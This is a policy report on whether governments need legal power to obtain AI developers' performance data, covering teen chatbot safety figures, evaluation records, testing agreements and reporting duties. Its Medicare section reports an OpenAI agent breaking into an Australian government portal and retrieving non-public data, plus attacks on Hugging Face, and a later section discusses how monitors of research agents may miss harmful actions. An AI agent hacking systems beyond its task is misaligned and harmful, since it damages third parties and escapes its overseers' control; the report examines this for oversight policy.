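# Government access to frontier AI developers' performance data: legal powers, data needed and confidentiality

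## What performance data is and who holds it

Performance data is a company's records of what its AI system can do, how often it fails, how people use it, and what happens to those people and to others. For example, the rate at which a chatbot gives dangerous advice to minors is the number of dangerous answers to minors divided by the number of conversations in which such an answer could have occurred. The second number is the exposure, like miles driven in a car accident rate. Both numbers come from the company's own records, so a public authority cannot work out the rate from outside the company.

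The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), published on October 7, is a recent attempt by outsiders to answer the question. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a US watchdog on children's media. Its researchers posed as teenagers and sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, some before and some after OpenAI launched a teen mode on August 18. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, the testers wrote 390 prompts about mental health for one part of the test, and three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of them called for a crisis response. ChatGPT gave a hotline number in 33% of those cases before the launch and in 23% after it.

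The testers measured those rates on prompts they wrote themselves. Teenagers may send such messages more rarely, word them differently, or come to them after months of chat. The institute's own results suggest that chat history matters: parents' alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversation on sensitive topics, and more than a dozen new accounts triggered none. The timing of the tests is also in dispute. In the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson argued that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media answered that it had linked some of the accounts for long enough. A record of when the controls went live on each account would presumably settle the matter, and OpenAI would have that record.

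Surveys reach real teenagers, who can report how often they use a chatbot but are poorly placed to judge whether its advice was dangerous. The Family Online Safety Institute's *More Than Half of Teen AI Chatbot Users Use Them Daily* (2026) surveyed 1,003 American teenagers who use chatbots, and 51% said they did so every day. OpenAI published its first report on teen use on the same day as the institute's assessment. The figures in The Indian Express's *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* cover time and features. Less than 2% of teenagers use the chatbot for more than three hours at a stretch, and nearly half of the conversations with a break reminder led to a break or ended within five minutes. OpenAI chose what to count, and the article gives no rate of dangerous answers.

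### Developers, models and products

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined these as highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. They conceded that this definition was too imprecise for a statute and suggested that a legal definition start from the amount of computation used in training.

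Lawmakers have since set thresholds based largely on training computation. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a reference for laboratory staff, lists them. California's SB 53 covers developers that have used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train one model, with stricter duties for those whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year. The safety duties of the EU AI Act start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. Computation is only a proxy for capability, since better data and algorithms can achieve the same performance with less computation.

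A model is the trained system that turns an input into an output. A product is what people open, and it contains much besides the model. ChatGPT for Teens, for example, is a set of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI switches on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute points out that it is neither a separate app nor a separate model. Some of the faults the institute found had little to do with the model. For instance, students could leave the study hours their parents had set by deleting a prefix from the message box. Testing the model alone would not reveal that fault, and a well-designed product can hide much of its model's bad behaviour.

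The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that investigates unfair or deceptive practices affecting consumers, also separated model testing from product testing in September 2025. Its *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) required providers of companion chatbots to describe the training and testing of each model they had developed and, as a separate item, the testing of each product before deployment, including any differences between age groups.

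Who holds the data depends on who develops the model, who runs it and who offers it to users. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, distinguish the developer of a model, the host that runs it on servers, and the application provider whose interface people use. OpenAI fills all three roles for ChatGPT, so it holds nearly all the data. Duolingo built Duolingo Max on OpenAI's GPT-4, so Duolingo receives the usage data as the application provider. The host also processes that data but owes Duolingo some confidentiality. If a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with the hardware can run it, and records of use may end up scattered among many small operators. Developers are therefore most likely to hold the data when they run their own chatbots, and less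 likely to when others build on their models.

### The records that one conversation leaves

Suppose that a 15-year-old, an hour into a conversation about schoolwork, writes to ChatGPT that she no longer wants to be alive.

The first record is the log, which contains her message, the reply, and session details such as the time and the account. OpenAI also has an estimate of her age from a machine-learning model. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, the model uses the age of the account, hours of activity, patterns of use, topics of conversation and the age the user stated. The estimate determines which version of the product she gets, and presumably whether later statistics count her conversation as one with a minor. Relying on it for those statistics would be a weakness, because the institute's adult-registered test accounts never switched to the teen version, even after the testers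 said they were 13.

The next kind of data is flags from a safety classifier, an automated filter that scores messages for signs of danger. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe conversations that the classifier catches. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that when unsafe conversations are rare, a classifier with good recall also produces many false alarms. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A hypothetical classifier that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of all other messages would produce 450 correct flags and 9,995 false ones per million messages, so only about 4% of its flags would be right. The number of flags is therefore a bad measure of how many people are in danger, and a company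 can change that number by moving the classifier's threshold even if nothing changes for its users.

People then review some of the flags. OpenAI's head of youth and families told Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content before the company notifies a parent, and that it aims to send the notice within an hour. A reviewer's decision is better evidence than the flag, and the time between the two is also a performance measure. The girl or a parent may also file a user report. The FTC asked companies for monthly complaint counts by topic and age group, the number of complaints they had escalated, and the complaints themselves with identities removed. Complaints undercount cases like this one, because a user in distress who welcomes a harmful answer has no reason to report it.

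The last category is aggregate statistics. OpenAI calculated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applied to the billion or more weekly users that the company claimed in September 2026, that would be about 1.5 million people a week, if the 2025 rate still holds. This figure describes the users, not the quality of the answers they receive. On quality, OpenAI reported that it had cut the rate of replies falling short of its own standard by an estimated 65%. It did not give the starting rate, so the fall could have been from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. It also did not break the figures down by age, so an outside reader can learn that the replies improved but cannot work out how often they still fall short for a 15-year-old.

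Many of these figures are operating metrics, which exist because the company needs them to run and adjust its product. The FTC asked for several, including daily and monthly active users and the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of minutes spent. It also asked how long companies keep each kind of data and how long they store it after a user asks them to delete it. Retention matters because once a company has deleted its logs, nobody can recompute the statistics drawn from them.

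### The records that one evaluation leaves

An evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. OpenAI runs some of its evaluations before releasing a model, and its tests on self-harm and suicide illustrate the records that such evaluations produce.

The first record is a written guide, which OpenAI calls a taxonomy, to the kinds of sensitive conversation and to what counts as a good or bad reply in each. Clinicians and other outside experts review the definitions. The second is the test set, in this case more than 1,000 difficult conversations picked because models were likely to fail on them. The tested version's replies and their grades are also records. An automated grader scored the new GPT-5 model at 91% compliant with the desired behaviour, against 77% for the previous version. Clinicians separately compared the new model's replies with those of GPT-4o,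 an older model, and found 52% fewer undesired answers on this topic.

Several things about these numbers can be seen only in the underlying file. The automated and human comparisons use different older models as baselines, so the two improvements do not measure the same change. Clinicians rating the same replies agreed only 71 to 77% of the time, so a score depends somewhat on who does the grading. The 9% failure rate is not the chance that a real user gets a bad reply. OpenAI warned that error rates on tests of this kind do not represent ordinary traffic, because it chose the cases for their difficulty. Finding out whether the true rate is a tenth or a hundredth of that would require the production logs.

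The decision to release a model also leaves records. For each assessment before deployment, the FTC asked for the version tested, the main metrics and thresholds, the safeguards the company rejected and why, and the job title of whoever approved the release. A score is hard to interpret without the threshold. The Youth AI Safety Institute set its own threshold at 95% for five severe harms, and the teen version of ChatGPT scored below it on three. OpenAI's post gives no pass mark for its 91%. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but a company that required 90% would have made a very different decision on OpenAI's result from one that required 99%.

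### Publishing, reporting, answering and testing

"Transparency" can refer to four different practices. A company can publish data to everyone. It can report to an authority on a schedule or after a defined event, as with an incident report, which is a notice that something harmful or dangerous has happened. It can answer an authority's demand for documents or figures, which under the EU AI Act takes the form of a request for information. Or it can let the authority test the model. Each of these can happen by agreement or under statutory access, meaning a legal right backed by penalties.

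| | By the company's choice | Under a legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing to everyone | OpenAI's 2025 figures on conversations about suicide | A safety framework on the company's website (California) |
| Reporting to an authority | Regular aggregate figures, as UK payment firms send to the national statistics office | Notice of a critical safety incident within 15 days (California) |
| Answering a demand | A reply to an informal request, for instance for a user count | Sworn answers to an FTC order within 45 days |
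| Letting an authority test | Tests before release by UK AISI or CAISI | Model access at the request of the EU AI Office |

The FTC and four other public bodies come up repeatedly below. California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives the incident reports that developers must file under SB 53. The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests models by agreement with their developers, as does the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department. Both institutes already had voluntary agreements when Stein and colleagues wrote in 2024, when each was still called the AI Safety Institute.

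The distinction between voluntary and statutory is less clear in Europe than the table suggests. The EU's Code of Practice, which describes how to comply with the AI Act, binds only the companies that sign it, and Meta declined. But according to Kodama and Chen, a developer that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements, and the Commission warns in its guidelines that such a developer may face more requests for information and access to its models.

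The form of access also limits which questions an authority can answer. A test before release yields data on what a model can do, and it cannot yield a rate of harm to minors, because no minor has used the model yet. A published figure answers the question that the company, or the legislature, chose. With a demand the authority picks the question, and the FTC's came fairly close to the one about dangerous advice. The FTC sent its 2025 order to seven companies, using a power that, as Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* explains, allows a broad study without a specific law enforcement action. (The investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others that the agency confirmed on September 30, 2026, and that Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, describes, is a separate matter, and could end in enforcement.)

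The order required each company to list every output it had associated with a harmful effect, with the date and the affected user's age group, and to report its monthly users in each age group. An analyst could use these data to compute the rate of such outputs per user among minors. The rate could not be computed per conversation, because the FTC asked for percentiles of sessions and minutes but not the total number of conversations. It would also include only the harmful outputs that the company itself had noticed.

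## Why regulators may need a legal right to the data

Companies had to answer the FTC's order, so the agency could ask for more than outside testers can see. Regulators may need a standing right of that kind because the developer is usually the only party that sees how its system behaves in use. The developer also decides what to measure and which results to publish, as OpenAI did with its figures on conversations about suicide. It can stop publishing or cooperating at any time, and it usually faces no penalty for leaving out a figure that no law requires.

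Even a company acting in good faith may never have calculated the figure a regulator wants, because it measures what it needs to run its product. Companies also have an incentive to withhold unfavourable figures. Suppose that ten developers each know how often their chatbot gives dangerous advice to minors. The rate is 0.1% at five of them and 1% at the other five, and only the five with the low rate publish it. The average of the published rates is 0.1%, while the true average is 0.55%.

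Customer pressure may not be enough to make AI companies disclose their performance data. Economists commonly argue that customers should assume the worst of a silent company, so nearly every company ends up disclosing. This works when customers know that the company has the figure and can compare it with a rival's. Parents choosing a chatbot don't know which figures exist, and if two companies count "dangerous advice" differently, nobody can compare their numbers.

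### How the demand for access grew

More than a year before ChatGPT appeared, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) pointed out in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments had no measures of AI comparable to the inflation figures they use to manage the economy or the traffic counts they use to plan roads. They predicted that without such measures, new systems would keep surprising policymakers, who would then legislate in a hurry and with poor information. They also expected companies to pay for measurement schemes that suited their own commercial interests.

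The 2021 paper proposed public staff, public test sets and continuous testing, without a legal right to company data. A footnote ruled out privileged access, with governments expected to see no more than an ordinary customer would. One of the paper's main examples was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that now houses CAISI. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found significant differences in performance between demographic groups. An outsider can run such a test because it has the photographs and knows who is in them. It cannot test how a chatbot treats a teenager over several months in the same way, because the company holds those conversations. The paper therefore supports the claim that governments know too little, but it does not argue for forcing companies to share data.

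Anderljung and colleagues did argue for it two years later, although their group included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft (who may not all have endorsed every claim). They thought that self-regulation would probably be insufficient for frontier models and that a supervisory authority might need power to request information, inspect sites and require audits. Companies might also have to report serious accidents unprompted. They reasoned that enforcement depends on information, since a fine for breaking a safety standard deters nobody if the authority can't discover the breach. The right to data therefore follows from having binding rules, and their argument supports it only for the severe public safety risks that their rules would cover. Anyone who wants data on any harm chatbots do to teenagers has to argue separately that such harm justifies binding rules.

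*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes what developers should report and to whom. Only governments would receive details of training runs and statistics on use. Governments, other participating developers and independent experts would receive test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and accounts of incidents, including near misses. The paper draws a comparison with aviation regulators, who can inspect new aircraft technology, and financial regulators, who get early access to new products.

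Kolt and colleagues left open whether reporting should be voluntary or mandatory, but the voluntary version shows why people keep proposing mandatory reporting. A developer that reports its failures takes a business risk that silent competitors avoid. To address this, they suggested sharing safety information only with developers that contribute some, and having developers pay a deposit that they get back gradually if they report in good faith. Withholding the deposit would in effect be a penalty, and someone would need the authority to impose it. For the mandatory version, they proposed legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

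Some writers who are wary of regulating models directly also give priority to information. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, written before Ball joined the White House science office, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) wrote that the chief task of frontier regulation, for now, is arguably to help policymakers and the public understand the risks. They took no position on which duties a law should contain, so the paper does not endorse any particular power to demand data.

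### Voluntary access in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. The company gave access only to selected technology partners and security companies. By May, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*, UK AISI was the only European authority that had tested the model directly. The European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and still had no access. OpenAI had offered the Commission its own security model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, on its own initiative.

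Supporters of compulsion can say that the Commission's access to two comparable models depended on each company's willingness to grant it. Opponents can say that a body with no statutory powers gained access while the Commission, which had the AI Act, did not. The opponents' point is weaker than it looks, because the Commission could enforce the Act against such developers only from August 2026, when the AI Office made requests under those powers. The negotiations in May took place without an enforceable right to access. It is also unclear whether Anthropic refused anything. When a Bloomberg journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access, its spokesperson avoided the question. He also gave no specifics about how the Commission would secure such a model, which a developer could reasonably want to know before granting access.

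The US arrangement is broader. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024 and, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5, 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide.

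These arrangements depend on the companies' consent. The Next Web noted that companies can withdraw at any time, and that CAISI can neither subpoena documents nor block a release. A company that found a dangerous capability could legally skip the test and release the model anyway. The main pressure on companies to cooperate is the prospect of legislation, and that pressure is weak when the government says it prefers light regulation. President Trump's executive order of June 2 kept the system voluntary. It told agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and it ruled out mandatory licensing or preclearance.

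In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. This would make the office harder to abolish, but would not by itself oblige companies to submit models. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would make submission mandatory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to review it and could take 30 more, and the company could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

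Even if these tests were mandatory, they would leave out most of the data discussed here. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* objected that a laboratory test before release is a single point of intervention, and quoted a CAISI report that calls monitoring after deployment crucial. The CAISI agreements allow for assessment after release, but NIST describes their purpose as national security testing and does not mention logs, complaints or usage data.

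### The Medicare portal

Under the voluntary agreements, CAISI tests models that companies choose to submit. In a 2026 incident in Australia, a company had to discover what its own system had done and then decide to disclose it. In June, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a public website of Medicare statistics run by Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The dates below come from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on November 23, as set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

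| Date (eastern Australia) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | An agent researching medical spending fails to get non-public data from another health agency, then hacks the Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past training and evaluation runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
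| September 11 | Agency staff find the email in a daily sweep, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw, informs the Australian Signals Directorate (the digital intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

(Some accounts date the breach to June 18, which it still was in the United States.)

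Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 23. He told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. OpenAI apologized five days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing on October 6, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the response "not good enough" and said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

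The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI had recorded the incident by day 54 and told Australia 29 days later, and the Australian government took another nine days to pass the notice to the prime minister's office. A 15-day reporting deadline, like California's, would have brought the notice forward two weeks, to about August 27. A law that named the recipient would also have kept the notice out of a public inbox. Neither rule would have shortened the first 54 days. OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed its records after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. To catch it sooner, the company would have had to monitor its agents while they ran, which a duty to report does not require.

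A reporting duty can also miss incidents if its scope is too narrow. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill from July, would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI says the Australian breaches happened during internal training and evaluation, and the model was unreleased. The bill as described would therefore probably not have required OpenAI to report them.

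Services Australia used its own server logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI admitted, although the agency had apparently not noticed the intrusion for nearly three months. Only OpenAI could explain what the agent had been doing and why, so the Signals Directorate had to ask the company for context. The government also had its own reasons to keep the matter quiet, and the agency's security chief wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. With a statutory right to the data, the government would have known sooner, but the public would have known sooner only if the law had also required publication.

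### The case against compulsion

The CAISI agreements are the best evidence that voluntary cooperation can work better than legal compulsion. In less than two years the office went from agreements with two companies to agreements with five, and it tests unreleased models with their safeguards removed, sometimes in classified settings. The Gottheimer bill, by contrast, had only been referred to committees by late November. A company bound by a statute also has reason to hand over only what the statute lists, after its lawyers have reviewed it, and its engineers may become less willing to talk freely with evaluators.

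This objection is strong for tests of dangerous capabilities, because the company also benefits from them. NIST lists product improvements among the purposes of the agreements. The objection is much weaker for data on harm to users. A developer gains little by telling a government how often its model gives dangerous replies to 15-year-olds, especially if the rate is high. A legal minimum also would not necessarily end voluntary work that goes beyond it, though lawmakers would have to write it so that companies don't treat the minimum as the limit.

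Critics also doubt that agencies could use the data. CAISI has fewer than 200 staff, while the companies it tests have tens of thousands of researchers. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that a government short of technical expertise will waste its attention if it tries to cover too much. Services Australia's handling of OpenAI's email is another reason for doubt. Data that agencies collect but don't use can still be stolen, which is why Anderljung and colleagues wanted authorities to collect only what is clearly necessary and show it to few people.

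Regulators can best deal with a shortage of staff by asking for less data and hiring more people. A regulator that collects one well-defined rate from each large developer every month needs a few good statisticians, not a team that could evaluate a frontier model from scratch. Kolt and colleagues wanted any mandatory scheme to include funding for staff. Agencies that wait for staff before collecting data may wait indefinitely, because a legislature has little reason to fund analysts before there is data to analyse. But a shortage of staff does count against broad demands for logs and documents by an agency that has no plan for reading them.

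Another objection is that existing law may be enough. The strongest evidence is the FTC's 2025 order, which compelled answers using a power that predates chatbots. People injured by a product can also sue, and a court can then order the company to produce internal records. These routes also largely rely on compulsion, so the disagreement is over whether governments need a new power or should use the ones they have.

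Existing law leaves two gaps. A one-off order provides data from a single point in time, but a regulator that wants to know whether a rate is falling needs the same figure, calculated in the same way, at regular intervals. A lawsuit needs a victim who knows about the harm and can connect it to the product. After the Medicare breach, there was no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records, so no patient had an obvious injury to sue over, and for weeks nobody outside OpenAI knew there was anything to investigate. Existing law seems to work better for visible harm to individuals than for small increases in risk across many users. If 1% of replies to some group are dangerous instead of 0.5%, no single victim can show that she was one of the extra cases.

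Reporting also costs money, and the cost falls hardest on small firms. Suppose compliance takes a team costing $5 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a company earning $50 million, and 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. A large developer could welcome a reporting requirement because it keeps competitors out.

Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small developers, as California does by applying its stricter duties only above a revenue threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed a similar test based on what a company spends on AI research, and counted only five to ten frontier firms in the United States. They preferred it to a threshold based on the computation used in training, which covers more companies as computing gets cheaper and can still miss capable models such as OpenAI's small o1-mini. With an exemption, the regulator will receive no data from a small company that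 builds a dangerous model cheaply. That gap seems acceptable for data on harm to consumers, since small companies have fewer users, but less so for data on dangerous capabilities.

The last objection, which Kolt and colleagues acknowledged, is that a legal obligation to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A developer that tests its chatbot on 1,000 conversations about self-harm and finds 90 bad answers has a result to report, which a plaintiff might also quote, while a developer that runs no test has nothing to report. The Medicare breach raises the same difficulty, because OpenAI had something to disclose only after it chose to search its old records. Companies that want to protect trade secrets have a further reason to keep results out of files they might have to hand over.

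Kolt and colleagues' remedy was a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability arising from what they report. If lawmakers drew the protection too widely, injured users might lose the right to rely on a company's own test results in court. A narrower version could stop the regulator from fining a company merely because a reported result is bad, without limiting private lawsuits.

A duty to measure deals with the problem more directly. The law would require each covered developer to calculate a specified rate, on a specified sample, at specified intervals, and would punish a missing figure as heavily as a false one, so developers would gain nothing by not looking. OpenAI has told the Australian parliament that it will review its agents' tests back to November 2025 and monitor future training more closely. A duty to measure would make such promises binding on every large developer.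 The regulator would also have to decide in advance which figures it needs and how companies must calculate them.

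## Which kinds of data a regulator would need

A regulator can choose which data to require by starting from what developers already measure or from the decisions it has to make. In *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) argued for starting from developers' own measurements. He compared them with bookkeeping, which medieval merchants invented to track their own ventures and which accountants turned into common standards centuries later. Under his proposal, AI companies would regularly report their operating metrics in a consistent form. An independent body would write the best of these metrics into standards, an agency would enforce the standards, and auditors would check the numbers.

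Reporting figures that companies already use to steer their products takes little extra work, and companies have a reason to get those figures right. O'Reilly also feared that regulators without operational detail would write rules that sound plausible but don't work. But he passed on a warning from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that harms to society need longer and broader measurement than corporations usually carry out, and he accepted that national security might require rules in advance of industry practice.

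Accounting standards took decades to develop. The US securities laws of 1933 and 1934 required companies to file regular, standardised reports, but the body that now writes the standards dates from 1973. In 2024, O'Reilly and the economist Ilan Strauss set up the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council to work towards equivalent standards for AI. The project admitted in *One Year Later* (2025) that agreeing on a standard language for such a new technology had been a struggle and that "we didn't get very far initially". It turned to telemetry, the automatic logs and dashboards that technology companies already use to monitor their systems, as a ready-made basis for audits.

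*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, by Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (October 2025), draws on the rules about what companies must tell investors. The shorter *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah* (2025) uses whether a matter moves markets as the test. Investor disclosure would miss much of what a safety regulator wants, because a rise in dangerous advice to teenagers might never move a share price, and in November 2026 Anthropic was still preparing to list its shares.

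*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), published by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties organisation, described a "use case information gap". Companies let researchers probe their products for faults but gave them no data on how people used those products. Probing can show that a harm is possible, but a policymaker also needs to know how common it is. Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice to one in ten of the 1,000 people who ask about a rare drug, and to one in 1,000 of the 10 million who ask about a common painkiller. A tester will find the first fault quickly but may never find the second, which affects 10,000 people instead of 100.

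Stein and colleagues listed nine data points that governments could start requesting and gave a use, a drawback and a precedent from another industry for almost every one. They also noted that some requests might be unnecessary, since a survey may be enough to establish the size of the user base, and a regulator gains little from collecting data on minutes of downtime when competition already pushes companies to keep their models online.

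None of these proposals covered how much of a developer's own research its AI does. OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on this in September 2026. A regulator concerned with consumers and public safety would want this data too, bringing the number of categories to seven.

### Training scale and inputs

The record of a training run lists the chips the developer used and for how long, the total computation, the cost, and the sources and amount of data. The developer compiles this record, but if it rents its chips, the cloud provider's bills also contain some of the same information.

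A regulator needs to know the total computation used to train a model to determine which companies its rules cover. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 28 hours and California's 10^26 in under 12 days. An outsider may be able to estimate the size of such a cluster, but not whether the developer used it during those 12 days to train one model, train ten, or answer users' questions.

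Computing records would also show whether a developer had really paused work on a model. In August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI restricted work on the model to more secure research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week, the share of computing for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that went to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

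Those percentages imply that Astra-class work had taken about a quarter of the computing, and that the total fell by only about 2%. A government that had negotiated a slowdown would conclude from the Astra figure alone that it had got one, and from the total alone that the company had done nothing. It would need both figures, and a prior agreement on which one the slowdown applied to.

A regulator would also need a record of the model's training data. If that data contained the questions of a public test, the model's score on that test is too high, and without the record the regulator can't tell whether a high score comes from capability or from training on the test.

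### Evaluation results, including failed and unpublished runs

A regulator would need the results of every run of an evaluation, because a developer that runs a test several times can publish only the best result. Suppose that a chatbot answers 93% of difficult conversations acceptably and that the pass mark is 95%. On a fresh sample of 200 conversations, it will pass by chance about one time in six. If the developer tests it on five such samples, the chatbot has about a 60% chance of passing at least once. If the developer then publishes only a passing run, the published result is true, but the chatbot still falls short of the standard.

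A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out. To tell which, a regulator would need records showing which tools the testers gave the model, how many tries they allowed, and whether the model did better in runs that the developer left out of its reported results.

A regulator needs to judge whether the evidence supports a developer's conclusion about a model, because a conclusion can be right even when the evidence for it is thin. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report which concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automating AI research was very low. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, reviewed the report and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with this conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion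 because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of its own staff about how they used the model, and METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and finer answer options. A regulator that had received only the conclusion could not have noticed these problems with the survey. Regulators who see only published results also can't learn from failed tests, which matters because other companies may still be relying on a test that one developer abandoned for giving confusing answers.

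### Safeguard performance

Safeguards include filters that block dangerous replies, software that monitors AI agents, and people who review what the software flags. The useful records are each safeguard's miss rate, false alarm rate, and coverage, meaning the share of activity it checks. With these records, a regulator can determine whether the safeguards a company advertises work, not only whether they exist.

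Anthropic published some of these figures for its own research agents in September 2026. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, about 30,000 agents were at work at any time on the company's most-used internal platform, and a monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August, or at least 21,000 actions. A separate system checks actions afterwards and, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which people see about 50.

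None of these numbers measures what share of harmful actions the monitor misses. One block in 47,000 could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor rarely notices. The company could have people check a random sample of the actions that the monitor let through, but if only one in 100,000 of those were harmful, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitor catches requires fewer checks, but it measures only the kinds of misbehaviour that the testers thought of. A regulator would probably want the result of this test together with a description of what the testers planted.

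Stein and colleagues warn that reporting misuse may give companies an incentive to detect less of it. This is a serious problem for counts of declined requests or closed accounts, because a company with a weak filter reports fewer of both and looks better. Asking for a miss rate reverses the incentive, since a company that detects less must report a higher rate. Stein and colleagues also warn that reported information about misuse helps attackers, and this concern applies even more strongly to miss rates.

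### Usage by task, sector and user group

Application providers and hosts hold usage records, which cover how many people use a system, what they use it for, in which industries and places, and through which product. A regulator can use them to learn which risks deserve its attention and which industries depend on a few models. Stein and colleagues suggest breaking down the volume of use by standard industry code. A regulator could then see, for example, that many employers screen job applicants with the same few systems, in which case one system's bias could shut the same people out of many jobs.

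Nicholas gives the example of Google, which in 2024 stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering any question about elections after researchers found that chatbots often gave false information about US elections. Nobody outside the company could judge whether this prevented a great deal of misinformation or mostly kept people from learning where to vote, because that depends on how many people had been asking about elections and what they asked.

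Developers publish some usage data voluntarily. Anthropic is the clearest case, and publishes a series of reports called the Economic Index. One edition counted more than 3,000 distinct work tasks on its chatbot, and the ten most common made up 24% of the conversations sampled. An earlier edition, from September 2025, found that 77% of business use through its programming interface was automation, in which the customer hands the task over, compared with about half of use on the chatbot. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery*, published on November 5, 2026, analyses 207,000 research sessions. A labour ministry could use all of this, but could compare it with OpenAI's or Google's figures only if those companies counted tasks in the same way.

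Nicholas considered three ways for researchers to get more data. Users can donate their own chat histories, which raises few privacy concerns, but the volunteers are unrepresentative. Companies can publish summary statistics, which protect users but let the company choose the method. Companies can also give researchers direct access to logs, which carries the greatest risk to privacy and trade secrets. He left information about the users themselves out of scope because it makes them easier to identify. That seems to rule out breakdowns by age, which a regulator concerned with teenagers needs, so the regulator would have to get them as totals calculated by the company.

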